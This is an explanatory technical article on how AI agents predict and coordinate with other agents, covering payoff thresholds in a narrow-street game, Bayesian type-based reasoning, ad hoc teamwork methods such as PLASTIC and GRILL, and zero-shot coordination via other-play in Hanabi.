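# How AI agents should model other AI agents they must coordinate with

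## What a model of another agent is, and when it matters

Agent modelling is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how one autonomous system can predict what another will do. In this field, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to reach a goal, such as a self-driving car, a program that sets prices, or a language-model agent (a large language model that sends messages and uses tools for a person or organisation). *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) traces the subject back to the early years of game theory and to fictitious play, a 1951 procedure in which each player predicts the other's next move from the frequencies of its past moves. Research on chess, poker, robot soccer and automated dialogue has added other methods.

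An agent's counterpart is the other agent it has to predict, which may be a partner, a rival or something in between. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Some policies are deterministic, so they always give the same action for the same history, while others involve chance. A model of another agent is anything inside an agent that produces predictions about a counterpart. Albrecht and Stone define it as a function that takes some portion of the interaction history and returns a prediction about some property of the counterpart, such as a goal, a belief or a rough class like "aggressive". Often the property is the counterpart's next action, and the model then outputs P(a | H), the probability that the counterpart takes action a after history H.

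After predicting what its counterpart will do, an agent must still choose its own action. The simplest way to choose is to take the best response, the action that does best if the agent's model of the counterpart is right.

Software, unlike a person, can sometimes be read. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, discuss programs that see each other's source code before they choose. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers running a copy of the other agent to see what it does, which can fail if the original uses randomness that the simulator cannot predict. Agents built by rival companies seldom give each other either kind of access. An agent is opaque if others cannot inspect its code, instructions or goals, so they can judge it only by what it does and says.

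### Two vehicles in a narrow street

Two vehicles meet on a street where parked cars leave room for only one to pass. They cannot communicate, and each must either go or wait. The table gives our vehicle's payoffs, and the other vehicle's are symmetric.

| | Counterpart goes | Counterpart waits |
|---|---|---|
| We go | −10 (collision) | 4 |
| We wait | 2 | 0 (both stuck) |

If the counterpart goes with probability p, going earns −10 with probability p and 4 with probability 1 − p, an average of 4 − 14p. Waiting earns 2 with probability p and 0 otherwise, an average of 2p. The averages are equal at p = 0.25, so going is the best response when p is lower and waiting is the best response when p is higher. The threshold is so low because a collision is far worse than a delay.

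An agent's predictions are calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, across all the meetings in which it says 0.1, the counterpart should go in about one out of ten. Suppose an agent believes p = 0.1 when the truth is 0.6. It goes, expecting to earn 2.6, but earns −4.4 on average, which is 5.6 less than the 1.2 it would have earned by waiting. An estimate of 0.9 would also have been wrong, but it would not have reduced the agent's earnings, because the agent would have correctly waited. An error reduces average earnings only when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. The agent loses 16p − 4 on average by going when it should wait, which can reach 12, but at most 4 by waiting when it should go, where the average loss is 4 − 16p.

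Agents can also do badly when both are cautious. If each believes p = 0.8, each expects to earn −7.2 by going and 1.6 by waiting, so both wait and earn 0. They will keep waiting unless something changes their estimates. This is a deadlock, a state in which each agent waits for another and none can proceed. Robotaxis have got into standoffs too. In *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, Alvarez (2026) reported one that left a Tesla Cybercab stuck between two Waymos.

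An agent can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. Suppose 40% of the vehicles in a made-up town always go and 60% always wait. An agent that predicts a 0.4 chance of the other vehicle going at every meeting is perfectly calibrated. It waits each time and averages 0.8 per meeting. An agent that could tell the two kinds apart on sight would go when it met a waiter, wait otherwise, and average 3.2. Working out what kind of agent the other one is would therefore be worth 2.4 per meeting in this town.

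These calculations assume that p does not depend on our own choice. That assumption fails when the counterpart is a copy of us. Two identical deterministic agents in a symmetric position always choose alike, so they can only get 0 or −10. Acting on their shared estimate of p also makes it wrong. If the estimate is below 0.25, both go and the true value is 1. If it is above 0.25, both wait and the true value is 0.

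Randomising partly solves the problem. If each agent goes with probability exactly 0.25, the estimate is correct and neither gains by changing its policy alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. The outcome is still poor, because both vehicles wait in nine meetings out of sixteen and collide in one. Each averages 0.5, compared with 3 if they could take strict turns.

### Shared goals and mixed interests

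Both vehicles prefer an orderly passage to a crash or a blockage, but each would rather go first. Game theorists call this game chicken. It belongs to the large class of mixed-motive settings, in which the agents' interests only partly overlap. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes this class from common-interest settings, where the agents must rank all outcomes identically, and constant-sum settings, where one party's gain is another's loss. Two agents that want the same prize, which only one can win, are rivals even though their goals are symmetric.

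The street example suggests that agents with a shared goal still need to predict each other. If each vehicle earns 3 whenever exactly one of them passes, no matter which, their interests are identical. Going then earns 3 − 13p on average and waiting earns 3p, where p is the probability that the counterpart goes. The threshold falls from 0.25 to about 0.19, but an agent still has to estimate whether p is above or below it, because the shared goal doesn't determine which vehicle goes first.

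Common interest does make agents' announcements easier to trust. Hammond and colleagues point out that when agents have the same preferences, one can announce its action and the rest can follow, since nobody gains by lying. In the mixed-motive version of the street, both vehicles have a reason to announce that they are going. Hammond and colleagues consider real traffic close to the common-interest end, because the harm of a collision far outweighs the gain from getting slightly ahead. Research on ad hoc teamwork, in which agents cooperate with unknown teammates without prior agreement or joint training, takes a similar position. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) allows teammates private objectives as long as these do not conflict with the common task.

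Models matter least in two-player zero-sum games, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. A model is then mainly useful for exploiting the opponent's weaknesses. In the street example, a vehicle can also guarantee itself a payoff by going at random one time in eight, but that payoff averages only 0.5, whereas correctly predicting the other vehicle would earn it 2 or 4.

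### The main kinds of model

Albrecht and Stone sort the methods into seven families. Policy reconstruction infers the counterpart's decision rule from its observed actions, in the simplest case by counting how often it has taken each one. It can capture many behaviours but may need many observations. Type-based reasoning starts with a set of candidate policies, called types, and updates the probability of each as the counterpart acts. This works quickly if the set includes the right type, but misleads otherwise. Classification assigns a label such as "defensive", using a machine-learning model that designers usually train beforehand and cannot easily update during an encounter. Plan recognition infers the counterpart's goal, such as whether a van is parking or passing, and mostly assumes that the counterpart does not know it is being watched. Recursive reasoning simulates the counterpart's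 own reasoning about us, which takes a lot of computation and assumes that the counterpart is rational. Graphical models represent which facts and preferences influence each of the counterpart's decisions, but handle long sequences of decisions badly. Group modelling predicts several agents jointly, which matters when they act as a team. Implicit modelling falls outside the seven families. The agent makes no separate forecast, and its own policy incorporates its knowledge of others, which can make planning more efficient but leaves engineers less to inspect.

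The survey appeared before language-model agents were widely used. A language model that reads a transcript and predicts the other agent's next move fits the survey's definition of a model reasonably well, though it spans several of the families.

### How an AI counterpart differs from a human one

Many of these methods assume that the other agent's behaviour stays fixed, or that the modeller knows which factors affect its decisions. These assumptions hold only loosely for people and can fail completely for AI agents, which also pose some difficulties that people do not.

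A predictor's training data may not include the kind of AI agent it has to predict. Traffic recordings, for example, mostly show human drivers. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of traffic simulation, finds that most current approaches either model every road user as human-like, ignoring the distinct behaviour of automated vehicles, or focus on planning for a single vehicle. A predictor that models every road user as human-like may misclassify a robotaxi's long pause as an invitation to pass, because that is what a long pause by a human driver usually means.

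The counterpart may also be a copy of the agent itself. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that software, unlike people, is normally copied, and that different people may send near-copies of one program to act for them. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) add in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that users tend to pick from the same few most capable models. Exact copies are still rare, because they would need the same base model, quantization (the numerical precision at which the model runs), surrounding software and prompt.

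*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran independent instances of one model against each other in single-round games, without communication, and told each instance that its counterpart was running the same model. Identical reasoning helped when the two had to choose the same action, but often hurt when they had to choose different ones. In games of the second kind, several small open models scored below −0.5 on a scale where −1 is the worst joint outcome, 0 is the payoff of a Nash equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome. In chicken, most of the open models scored near zero. The two frontier models tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well in both kinds of game, so some models can avoid the failure. The experiment does not show why, since these two also ran on different infrastructure and for a different number of trials.

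Knowing that a counterpart is similar also doesn't tell an agent what the counterpart will do. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. They told each model how similar its counterpart was, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Six models went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of its decisions when similarity was 80%, then fell back to zero as similarity rose further. An agent that meets a near-copy therefore has to predict how the counterpart will respond to the similarity, as well as how similar they are.

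A third difference is that a fleet's driving habits can change overnight, while a human driver's change over years. The reporter Katherine Bindley recalled in an interview on the public radio station WUKY (2025) that Waymo's early cars were deferential, for example when they tied with another car at a four-way stop, where the more assertive driver usually goes. The company then set out to make them "confidently assertive", in the words of its product manager Chris Ludwick, quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). A pedestrian told the paper that a car caught him off guard by accelerating just after he had cleared its front. If such an update raised a fleet's p from 0.1 to 0.6, an agent using a model fitted to last month's encounters would make the mistake that loses 5.6 per meeting.

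Language-model agents can change with even less notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that providers alter a model's weights and safety policies behind an unchanged access point. It cites an early case from 2023, when the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June with no change of version. Paying customers did not expect the drop, and an outsider negotiating with the model would have had even less warning.

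Finally, an AI agent may follow hidden instructions. People also have private motives, but a written prompt can reverse an agent's behaviour from one meeting to the next while the agent looks the same. Two purchasing agents may run on the same model, one instructed to settle quickly and the other to hold out for the best possible price. Experience with the first can mislead an agent that later negotiates with the second, and recognising the underlying model does not reveal which instructions it was given.

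### When a rule makes a model unnecessary

Sometimes an agent needs no model of its counterpart because one action is best whatever the counterpart does, as in the standard analysis of the prisoner's dilemma. More often, it needs no model because an external rule or signal settles who does what. If the narrow street has a priority sign at one end, the vehicle with priority goes and gets 4, while the other waits and gets 2. Neither gains by breaking the rule alone, since the first would get 0 by waiting and the second would get −10 by going. A traffic light that favours each side half the time also settles who goes, and it gives each vehicle an average of 3, six times what they get by randomising separately. The light works even if the two agents are exact copies, because it makes their positions different.

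However, both agents have to follow the same rule. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving protocols, in which vehicles yield to the right for an ambulance or fire engine, and another on Indian conventions, in which they yield to the left. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but the clash does not depend on weak models, since each copy was following its own convention.

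Even when a rule applies to both agents, each still has to predict whether the other has noticed it and will follow it. For the vehicle with priority, going is the best response only if the probability that the other vehicle ignores the sign is below 0.25, the same threshold as before.

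## Working out what kind of agent the other one is

Recognising the other vehicle's kind on sight was worth 2.4 per meeting in the made-up town. But different kinds of agent often look the same, so an agent usually has to infer the kind from behaviour. Type-based reasoning does this by listing possible types and updating the probability of each as the other agent acts. John Harsanyi introduced types into game theory in 1967 to describe players who know things about themselves that others do not.

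### From a list of types to an action

The designer starts by listing the types the counterpart might be. Each type is a complete policy that gives a probability for every action after any history. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, treat a type as a black-box program that may come from an expert, the rules of the problem or recorded data. The agent also needs a prior, P(θ), the probability it gives to each type θ before seeing the counterpart act.

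After each action, the agent multiplies the probability of every type by the likelihood of that action, meaning the probability the type gave to it in advance. It then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. This is Bayes' rule, and it yields the posterior:

P(θ | H) = P(θ) L(H | θ) / Σ P(θ′) L(H | θ′)

H is the history so far, L(H | θ) is the product of the probabilities that type θ gave to each of the counterpart's actions, and the sum runs over every type θ′ on the list. The agent then picks the action a with the highest expected value over all the types:

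V(a) = Σ P(θ | H) Σ π(b | H, θ) u(a, b)

The outer sum runs over types and the inner one over the counterpart's possible actions b. The term π(b | H, θ) is the probability that type θ takes action b, and u(a, b) is our payoff. In a longer interaction, the agent adds the best value it can expect from the next situation. Albrecht and colleagues call this full procedure Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination. Because looking ahead includes working out how beliefs would change, the agent sometimes favours an action because the response will be informative. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of steps, so practical agents look only a few steps ahead or sample some of the possible futures.

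Suppose the two vehicles in the narrow street now meet there every day. Our agent considers two types of counterpart, a "yielder" that goes 10% of the time and an "asserter" that goes 90% of the time, and starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. At the first meeting, the counterpart goes. Our agent multiplies each type's probability by the chance that the type would go, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the asserter and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the yielder. Dividing by their sum gives 90% and 10%. If the counterpart goes again, the products are 0.81 and 0.01, and the asserter's probability rises to about 99%. Our agent now forecasts a 0.89 chance that the counterpart will go, so it waits. If the counterpart had waited at the first meeting instead, the asserter's probability would have dropped to 10% and the forecast to 0.18, which is below the threshold of 0.25, so our agent would have gone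 after a single observation.

Now suppose the counterpart alternates between going and waiting. If it starts by going, the belief that it is an asserter rises to 90%, then falls back to 50% when it waits. This cycle repeats forever because neither type matches the counterpart. The damage depends on whether the counterpart starts by going or by waiting.

| Counterpart's pattern | Belief in asserter | Forecast of "go" | We | Counterpart | Our payoff |
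|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go first | 50% | 0.50 | wait | goes | 2 |
| | 90% | 0.82 | wait | waits | 0 |
| Wait first | 50% | 0.50 | wait | waits | 0 |
| | 10% | 0.18 | go | goes | −10 |

An agent that noticed the alternation would average 3 per meeting. Ours averages 1 against the counterpart that starts by going. Against the one that starts by waiting, it crashes at every second meeting and averages −5. It doesn't learn from the crashes because each one returns its beliefs to where they started.

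Beliefs that do settle can be just as wrong. A counterpart that goes at random 40% of the time will typically wait 30 times and go 20 times in 50 meetings. Each wait multiplies the odds in favour of the yielder by nine and each "go" divides them by nine, so ten more waits than goes make the odds about 3.5 billion to one. The agent then forecasts a 0.1 chance that the counterpart will go, so it goes itself and loses 1.6 per meeting on average, when waiting would have earned 0.8. A posterior near 100% shows only that one type fits much better than the others on the agent's list.

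### Joining a team of strangers

In 2010, Peter Stone and colleagues challenged AI researchers to build an agent capable of ad hoc teamwork. *Empirical Evaluation of Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Pursuit Domain* (Barrett, Stone and Kraus, 2011) describes how the challenge compared candidates. An examiner randomly picks a task and a reasonably competent team, removes one member, puts each candidate in that member's place in turn, and records how well the team does. After many rounds, the candidate with the higher total is the better teammate, but only for that set of tasks and partners. Earlier work on the problem was theoretical, and the 2011 paper reported the first experiments in a more complex setting.

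By 2017, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues had combined this work into one algorithm, PLASTIC (Planning and Learning to Adapt Swiftly to Teammates to Improve Cooperation), described in *Making Friends on the Fly*. It has two forms. PLASTIC–Model stores a model of each earlier kind of teammate. On a new team, it keeps a probability for every stored model and plans by simulating many possible futures, drawing one model for each simulation according to those probabilities. PLASTIC–Policy instead stores a policy for playing with each earlier team and a record of how situations changed while that team was playing. It compares what happens on the new team with the closest recorded situation for each old team, and follows the policy for the best match.

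Stored models suit tasks that the agent can simulate quickly, and they let it replan when a model changes. For tasks that are too complex to simulate well, stored policies are more suitable, but each policy fits a whole team, so the agent must learn another one if its teammates' behaviour changes.

Both forms replace Bayes' rule with a gentler update. Under Bayes' rule, a type that gives an action zero probability is ruled out for good as soon as that action occurs, even if it had predicted everything else correctly. PLASTIC multiplies the weight of each model by

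1 − η(1 − P(action | model))

and then normalises, with η set no higher than 0.5. At η = 0.5, a completely wrong prediction halves a model's weight instead of removing it. In the street, two "go" moves would raise the asserter to 75% rather than 99%. The agent would also stop crashing into the alternator that waits first, since its forecast would never fall below 0.39. Against the counterpart that goes 40% of the time, though, the gentler rule only delays the mistake. After 50 typical meetings, the odds favour the yielder by 236 to one. Barrett and colleagues preferred this rule for teammates missing from the stored set, on the strength of informal tests.

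PLASTIC–Model was tested in the pursuit game, in which four predators try to surround a randomly moving prey on a grid whose opposite edges connect. The score was the number of captures in 500 steps, averaged over 1,000 trials. It was compared with an agent that copied the behaviour of the teammate it replaced, as a designer might expect a good newcomer to do.

Copying teammates was a poor strategy even when the agent knew their policy exactly. On a 20 × 20 grid, with teammates that picked a new destination near the prey at every step, an agent that planned made 14.47 captures and one that copied made only 2.60. A harder test used 29 teams written by computer science students, who had been asked to catch the prey and had heard nothing about ad hoc teamwork. The PLASTIC–Model agent had only four hand-written models, none of them correct, but it made 13.36 captures, while the copying agent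 made 9.97. An agent that knew the students' actual programs did better still, so using the wrong models reduced captures, but they were close enough to be useful.

The agent could also learn its models from observation. It watched 50,000 steps of each earlier team and fitted a decision tree, a branching set of questions about positions and recent moves, to predict what a teammate would do. It still beat copying when it joined a student team it had never watched, after learning from the other 28. It also beat copying with 12 teams from an earlier class, so the result is less likely to have come from one class's shared habits. Watching the new team for 100 steps and combining that with the older records improved the score further.

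PLASTIC–Policy played a simplified version of simulated soccer, in which attackers try to score before the defenders take the ball. Its teammates came from six of the top eight entries in the 2013 RoboCup simulation league and from a widely shared base program. The agent practised for 100,000 episodes with each of the seven teams and then joined one without being told which. After five episodes, it ranked the correct policy first 90% of the time, although it took more than 15 episodes to give that policy a probability above 90%. The agent therefore benefited from acting on the leading policy before it was sure of it.

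In the version with two attackers and two defenders, PLASTIC–Policy soon scored about as often as an agent that knew its teammate. A single policy learned from all seven teams together scored in 38.2% of episodes. An agent that tried the seven policies and tracked goals needed about 1,750 episodes to match that figure and about 10,000 to reach 41.8%. A teammate's movements provide evidence at every step, while goals are rare and noisy evidence.

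The right policy was always among the seven in the soccer test, so the result shows that the agent could recognize a familiar team, not that it could adapt to a stranger. The pursuit tests included unfamiliar teams. In both games, Barrett and colleagues assumed that the agent knew how the environment worked, and that its teammates shared its goal and did not learn from it over time.

### When beliefs come out right

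Albrecht and colleagues extended a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer to prove that an agent using Bayes' rule eventually makes forecasts as close to the truth as one likes. The result holds if the counterpart keeps one type throughout, the agent's list includes that type, and no type starts with a probability of zero.

The agent may still never find out which type it faces. For example, two types might both cooperate as long as the agent does. If it defects, one type switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. An agent that always cooperates will never see a difference between them. If the agent instead defects and triggers permanent defection, it learns a little about which type it faces, but either type could have responded that way. The two types behave identically from then on, so the remaining doubt doesn't make the agent's forecasts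 worse.

The guarantee fails when the counterpart changes type. Suppose the list contains "always go" and "always wait", and the counterpart switches between them at random. Once both actions have occurred, each type has given zero probability to something that happened, so every type's probability is zero and Bayes' rule can't normalise the beliefs. Adding the likelihoods instead of multiplying them makes the beliefs converge on the true mixture. However, adding gives the wrong answer when the types act randomly. Against a genuine asserter in the street, the belief would settle at 82% instead of approaching 100%. Albrecht and colleagues proved that adding works if the types eventually become deterministic and stop choosing the same actions as each other. A designer therefore has to judge in advance whether the counterpart is likely to change.

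An agent's prior over the other agent's possible types can affect its average payoffs long after it has identified the true type. One study found this by running the method on a standard set of 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each, using ten ways of setting the prior. The agent had ten types to choose from, including the true one, and often identified it within three to five rounds. The effect lasted because the prior changed the agent's first moves, an adaptive counterpart responded to those moves, and play continued along a different path. A prior that favoured types against which the agent could earn a lot consistently raised the agent's own payoffs, although it had no influence on the counterpart's actual type. Planning further ahead reduced the effect of the prior in some games and increased it in others.

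### When wrong types are good enough

The students' teams showed that an agent can do well with incorrect types, and Albrecht and colleagues explain how with a small example. The counterpart plays left, right, left, right, and our agent completes its task as soon as their choices match. The agent's list of possible types contains "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated". Both types are wrong about half the time, but both predict "right" for the second round, so the agent succeeds by then whichever type it believes.

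If the only type on the list is "right, left, right, left", the agent picks the wrong side every time and never finishes. Albrecht and colleagues call such a list critical because the agent can get stuck in a loop, always expecting its next action to make progress when only some other action would. The alternator that waits first traps our vehicle in a similar way.

Errors in an agent's list of possible types matter only if they change the course of events. An agent with a wrong list provably completes its task as reliably and as quickly as one that knows the truth if the two resulting processes satisfy a condition called probabilistic bisimulation. Roughly, the condition holds if situations can be grouped so that both processes move between the groups with the same probabilities. Software can check this automatically, but it needs a description of how the true counterpart behaves, so the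 check is more useful for testing a simplified list against known agents than for judging a stranger.

A more practical safeguard is to add a type that learns. In the street example, this could be a counter that starts with even odds and records what the counterpart does after each "go" and after each "wait". If the agent gives the yielder, the asserter and the counter equal probabilities at first, and the counterpart alternates starting with "go", the agent assigns the counter a probability of 87% after five meetings and 99.7% after nine. By then, the counter also predicts the next move fairly well. It would miss a pattern that depended on the last two moves, so the list of types is broader but still incomplete.

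### Testing whether any type fits

A posterior over the counterpart's possible types compares those types only with each other, so it cannot show that all of them are wrong. Detecting that requires a statistical test of how surprising the counterpart's behaviour would be if it were of a given type.

The alternator illustrates the difference. Both the yielder and the asserter change their move from one meeting to the next with probability 0.18, since 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Eleven meetings give ten chances to change, so either type should change about twice. The alternator changes all ten times, which either type would do about six times in a million. The agent can therefore reject both types, even though its posterior has never ruled out either.

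A test can miss errors in behavior it doesn't measure. A counterpart that waits at every tenth meeting goes as often as an asserter should, so it passes a test based on that frequency. A test of the gaps between waits would expose it. The test that Albrecht and colleagues designed therefore combines several measures. It runs during the interaction and uses what it observes to estimate how much the combined score should vary if the type is correct. They proved that the test becomes correct as observations accumulate, and in their experiments it was accurate and took little computation. That long-run guarantee is less useful in traffic, where the first few meetings may include a collision. The agent also needs a fallback for when every type has failed the test, such as a cautious default action.

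### Learned descriptions in place of lists

Researchers have since replaced many hand-written lists of types with neural networks, as *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) describes. In LIAM, a method from 2021, one network compresses the agent's own recent observations and actions into a short row of numbers called an embedding. A second network has to predict the teammate's observations and actions from the embedding, so the embedding has to contain useful information about the teammate. The agent's policy then takes the embedding as an extra input. A driver halfway between a yielder and an asserter can get an embedding halfway between theirs, whereas a two-type list would push the agent towards treating the driver as one or the other. However, engineers lose a list they can read, and the embedding is only as good as the range of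 partners met in training.

*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that keeps a memory of what earlier teammates and opponents did. The agent retrieves relevant episodes and uses them to generate the settings of its policy network while it plays. It outperformed earlier methods in three families of games, including some with opponents as well as teammates, but it depends on having relevant behaviour in its memory.

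PLASTIC also assumed that the agent could see the whole situation. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) dropped that assumption. Its agent sees only a 5 × 5 window around itself and never observes its teammates' actions directly, even in training. The agent first practises with each known combination of team and task, learning a policy for each and recording what it saw and did. It then uses those records to train a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to identify the combination. On a new team, the network outputs a probability for each known combination at every step, and the agent blends its stored policies in proportion to those probabilities.

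Ribeiro and colleagues tested the agents in two games, collecting food and catching prey, on grids with up to 970,200 possible states. They scored each agent on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the performance of the teammate it replaced. A version built on a standard learning algorithm scored above 0.90 in 10 of 12 conditions, and a version that also learned to simulate its environment did so in 11.

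Random play is so slow that this scale makes the results look better than they are. On the larger prey grid, when the agent had to identify the task, the first version scored 0.85 but took 79 steps on average, compared with 12 for the original teammate and 18 for a similar agent that knew the task. It did much better when only the team was unknown, taking 33 steps on that grid compared with the original teammate's 42. The network identified tasks more easily than teams, so the slow episodes probably occurred because even brief uncertainty about the task causes long delays. RecBayes also assumes it has practised with both the team and the task, and it has no way to handle new ones.

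### Keeping several ways of cooperating open

Even a well-informed agent can adapt badly if it has learned only one way of cooperating. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a policy for its average score, which tends to push it towards a single dominant behaviour. *PADiff* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a soccer player who could pass to either of two teammates or shoot. If the player has learned only to shoot, recognising that a teammate is waiting for a pass will not help much.

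PADiff uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The model starts from a random action and refines it over several steps, using a summary of recent events. Different starting points can lead to different actions, so the policy can produce any of several good actions in the same situation. During training, the network also has to predict the team's future reward and a later state of the game, so that its internal features reflect what the team is trying to do. The agent doesn't need these predictions after training.

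Chan and colleagues trained four separate populations of teammates, using a method that pushed them to behave differently. Data from three populations trained the agent, and the fourth supplied 12 unfamiliar teammate policies for the tests, in one group of four and another of eight. PADiff had the highest average return in all six conditions:

| Game | Policies in test group | PADiff | Best earlier method |
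|---|---|---|---|
| Catching prey | 4 | 67.0 | 61.2 |
| Catching prey | 8 | 65.7 | 60.1 |
| Collecting food | 4 | 0.130 | 0.080 |
| Collecting food | 8 | 0.117 | 0.065 |
| Cooking | 4 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Cooking | 8 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The average improvement was 35%, but most of that comes from the food game, where every method scored close to zero. Without that game, the average is about 17%.

When the researchers gave the trained policy the same situation 1,000 times, it produced several distinct clusters of actions. This confirms that the policy can respond in more than one way, but not that it picks the response that suits its partner. Performance fell substantially when they removed either of the two predictions from training, which is better evidence that it does. PADiff still assumes that the agent sees the whole state and that everyone shares one reward. Its test partners were new, but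 they were trained by the same method as the familiar ones, so they may have been easier to work with than agents from another developer.

### Partners whose goals only partly match

The usual definition of ad hoc teamwork allows teammates to have private objectives, but Taylor-Davies and colleagues observe that most experiments give all agents the same reward. An agent trained that way doesn't need to determine whether cooperation is worthwhile. The researchers built two games in which cooperation is sometimes not worthwhile.

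In the simpler game, two agents move around a grid. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a corner that matches its own goals, but only if the other agent goes there too. An agent that reaches the centre alone gets 0.2. If the partner wants one of the same corners, our agent should join it there. If they have no corner in common, our agent should go to the centre. In the other game, agents collect three kinds of fruit, some of which take two agents to pick.

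The GRILL method separates choosing a goal from carrying it out. The agent first learns how to pursue each goal by imitating recorded agents, since the way to reach an apple is the same for every agent. It then learns by trial and error which goal to choose, given its own interests and its partner's. A variant, GRILL-M, adds a network like LIAM's that learns to predict the partner's actions.

Across 20 training runs, both versions earned more reward overall than three existing methods, including LIAM, and the gap was largest in the fruit game. In the corner game, when the agents' goals did not overlap, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning chose the centre less than 30% of the time and otherwise went to a corner where no partner would join it. In the fruit game, GRILL pursued goals that were both rewarding and achievable more than 90% of the time. Its remaining weakness was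 that, when the partner did share its goals, it passed up opportunities to cooperate slightly more often than the existing methods did.

In these tests the agent could see a slightly noisy signal of its partner's goals. Taylor-Davies and colleagues then varied the noise in the fruit game to see when modelling the partner helps. GRILL-M earned 5.5% more than plain GRILL with the original signal, 95% more with a very noisy one, and 143% more with none. Modelling the partner therefore helps most when its goals are hidden, as they usually are with opaque agents. The experiments covered only one partner at a time, in games where both agents could see everything and joint goals were always worth more than solo ones.

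## Training for partners never met before

An agent that infers its partner's type during play has to watch the partner first, and its early moves may do damage. Researchers have therefore tried to train agents to work well from the first move with independently trained partners they have never met. They call this zero-shot coordination.

The usual way to train a cooperative team is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Researchers test how it would do with strangers through cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Most studies pair agents trained by the same method. This is an easy test, because agents that pass it may still fail with another developer's agents, though agents that fail it are unlikely to do well with them.

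### Why self-play fails with strangers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one lever, and they receive a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent trained in self-play learns to pull one of the nine, because its copy always pulls the same lever and they get the maximum reward. Chance during training determines which of the nine it learns to pull. The choice is a convention, an arbitrary but shared way of picking among equally good joint actions, and only the agent's copies share it.

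Two separately trained agents choose the same lever one time in nine, so they average about 0.11. They would earn 0.9 if both pulled the odd lever, but agents trained through self-play never choose it because each can earn 1 with its copy by pulling another lever.

An agent does better by switching to the odd lever even if it thinks a stranger is only slightly more likely to pull that lever than any other. If it thinks the stranger will pull the odd lever with probability q and is otherwise equally likely to pull any of the other nine, the odd lever earns 0.9q on average and each of the others earns (1 − q)/9. The odd lever is therefore better once q exceeds about 0.11.

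Larger games leave room for many more conventions. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. They share a limited supply of hints, each of which points out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. A team scores up to 25 points, one for each card it plays in the right order, and normally gets zero if it makes three mistakes. Agents trained by a leading self-play method of the time scored 23.97 with their copies and 2.52 in cross-play. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

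Agents can also score low in cross-play for the simpler reason that they have never practised in the situations that unfamiliar partners create. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) studied Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes. In the layout called Counter Circuit, self-play agents scored 163 with copies of themselves and 59 in cross-play. The researchers then trained new agents, still only with copies, but started their practice from situations that had come up when separately trained agents played together. The cross-play score rose to 140. In another layout, Forced Coordination, the gap between self-play and cross-play shrank from 61 points to 8. The original agents had failed mostly because they lacked this practice, and much less because their conventions clashed.

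### Other-play

Other-play, the remedy that Hu and colleagues proposed, stops an agent from relying on arbitrary labels. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling its situations and actions that leave the game unchanged. In every training episode, each player then gets its own random relabelling, so the lever that one copy knows as number 3 may be number 7 to the other. The agent learns the policy with the highest average score under these conditions:

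π* = arg max E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

J is the team's expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, and E is the average over random relabellings φ. An agent that favours lever 3 now matches its relabelled copy only one time in nine, so during training that choice earns 0.11 on average. The odd lever has a different payoff from the rest, so no relabelling can swap it with another. It earns 0.9 every time, and the agent learns to pull it.

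In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 120 ways. Other-play raised the basic agent's cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding a training task, in which the agent predicted whether each of its cards was playable, raised the score to 22.07 with other-play and to 17.65 without it. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, with points won before a losing mistake still counted.

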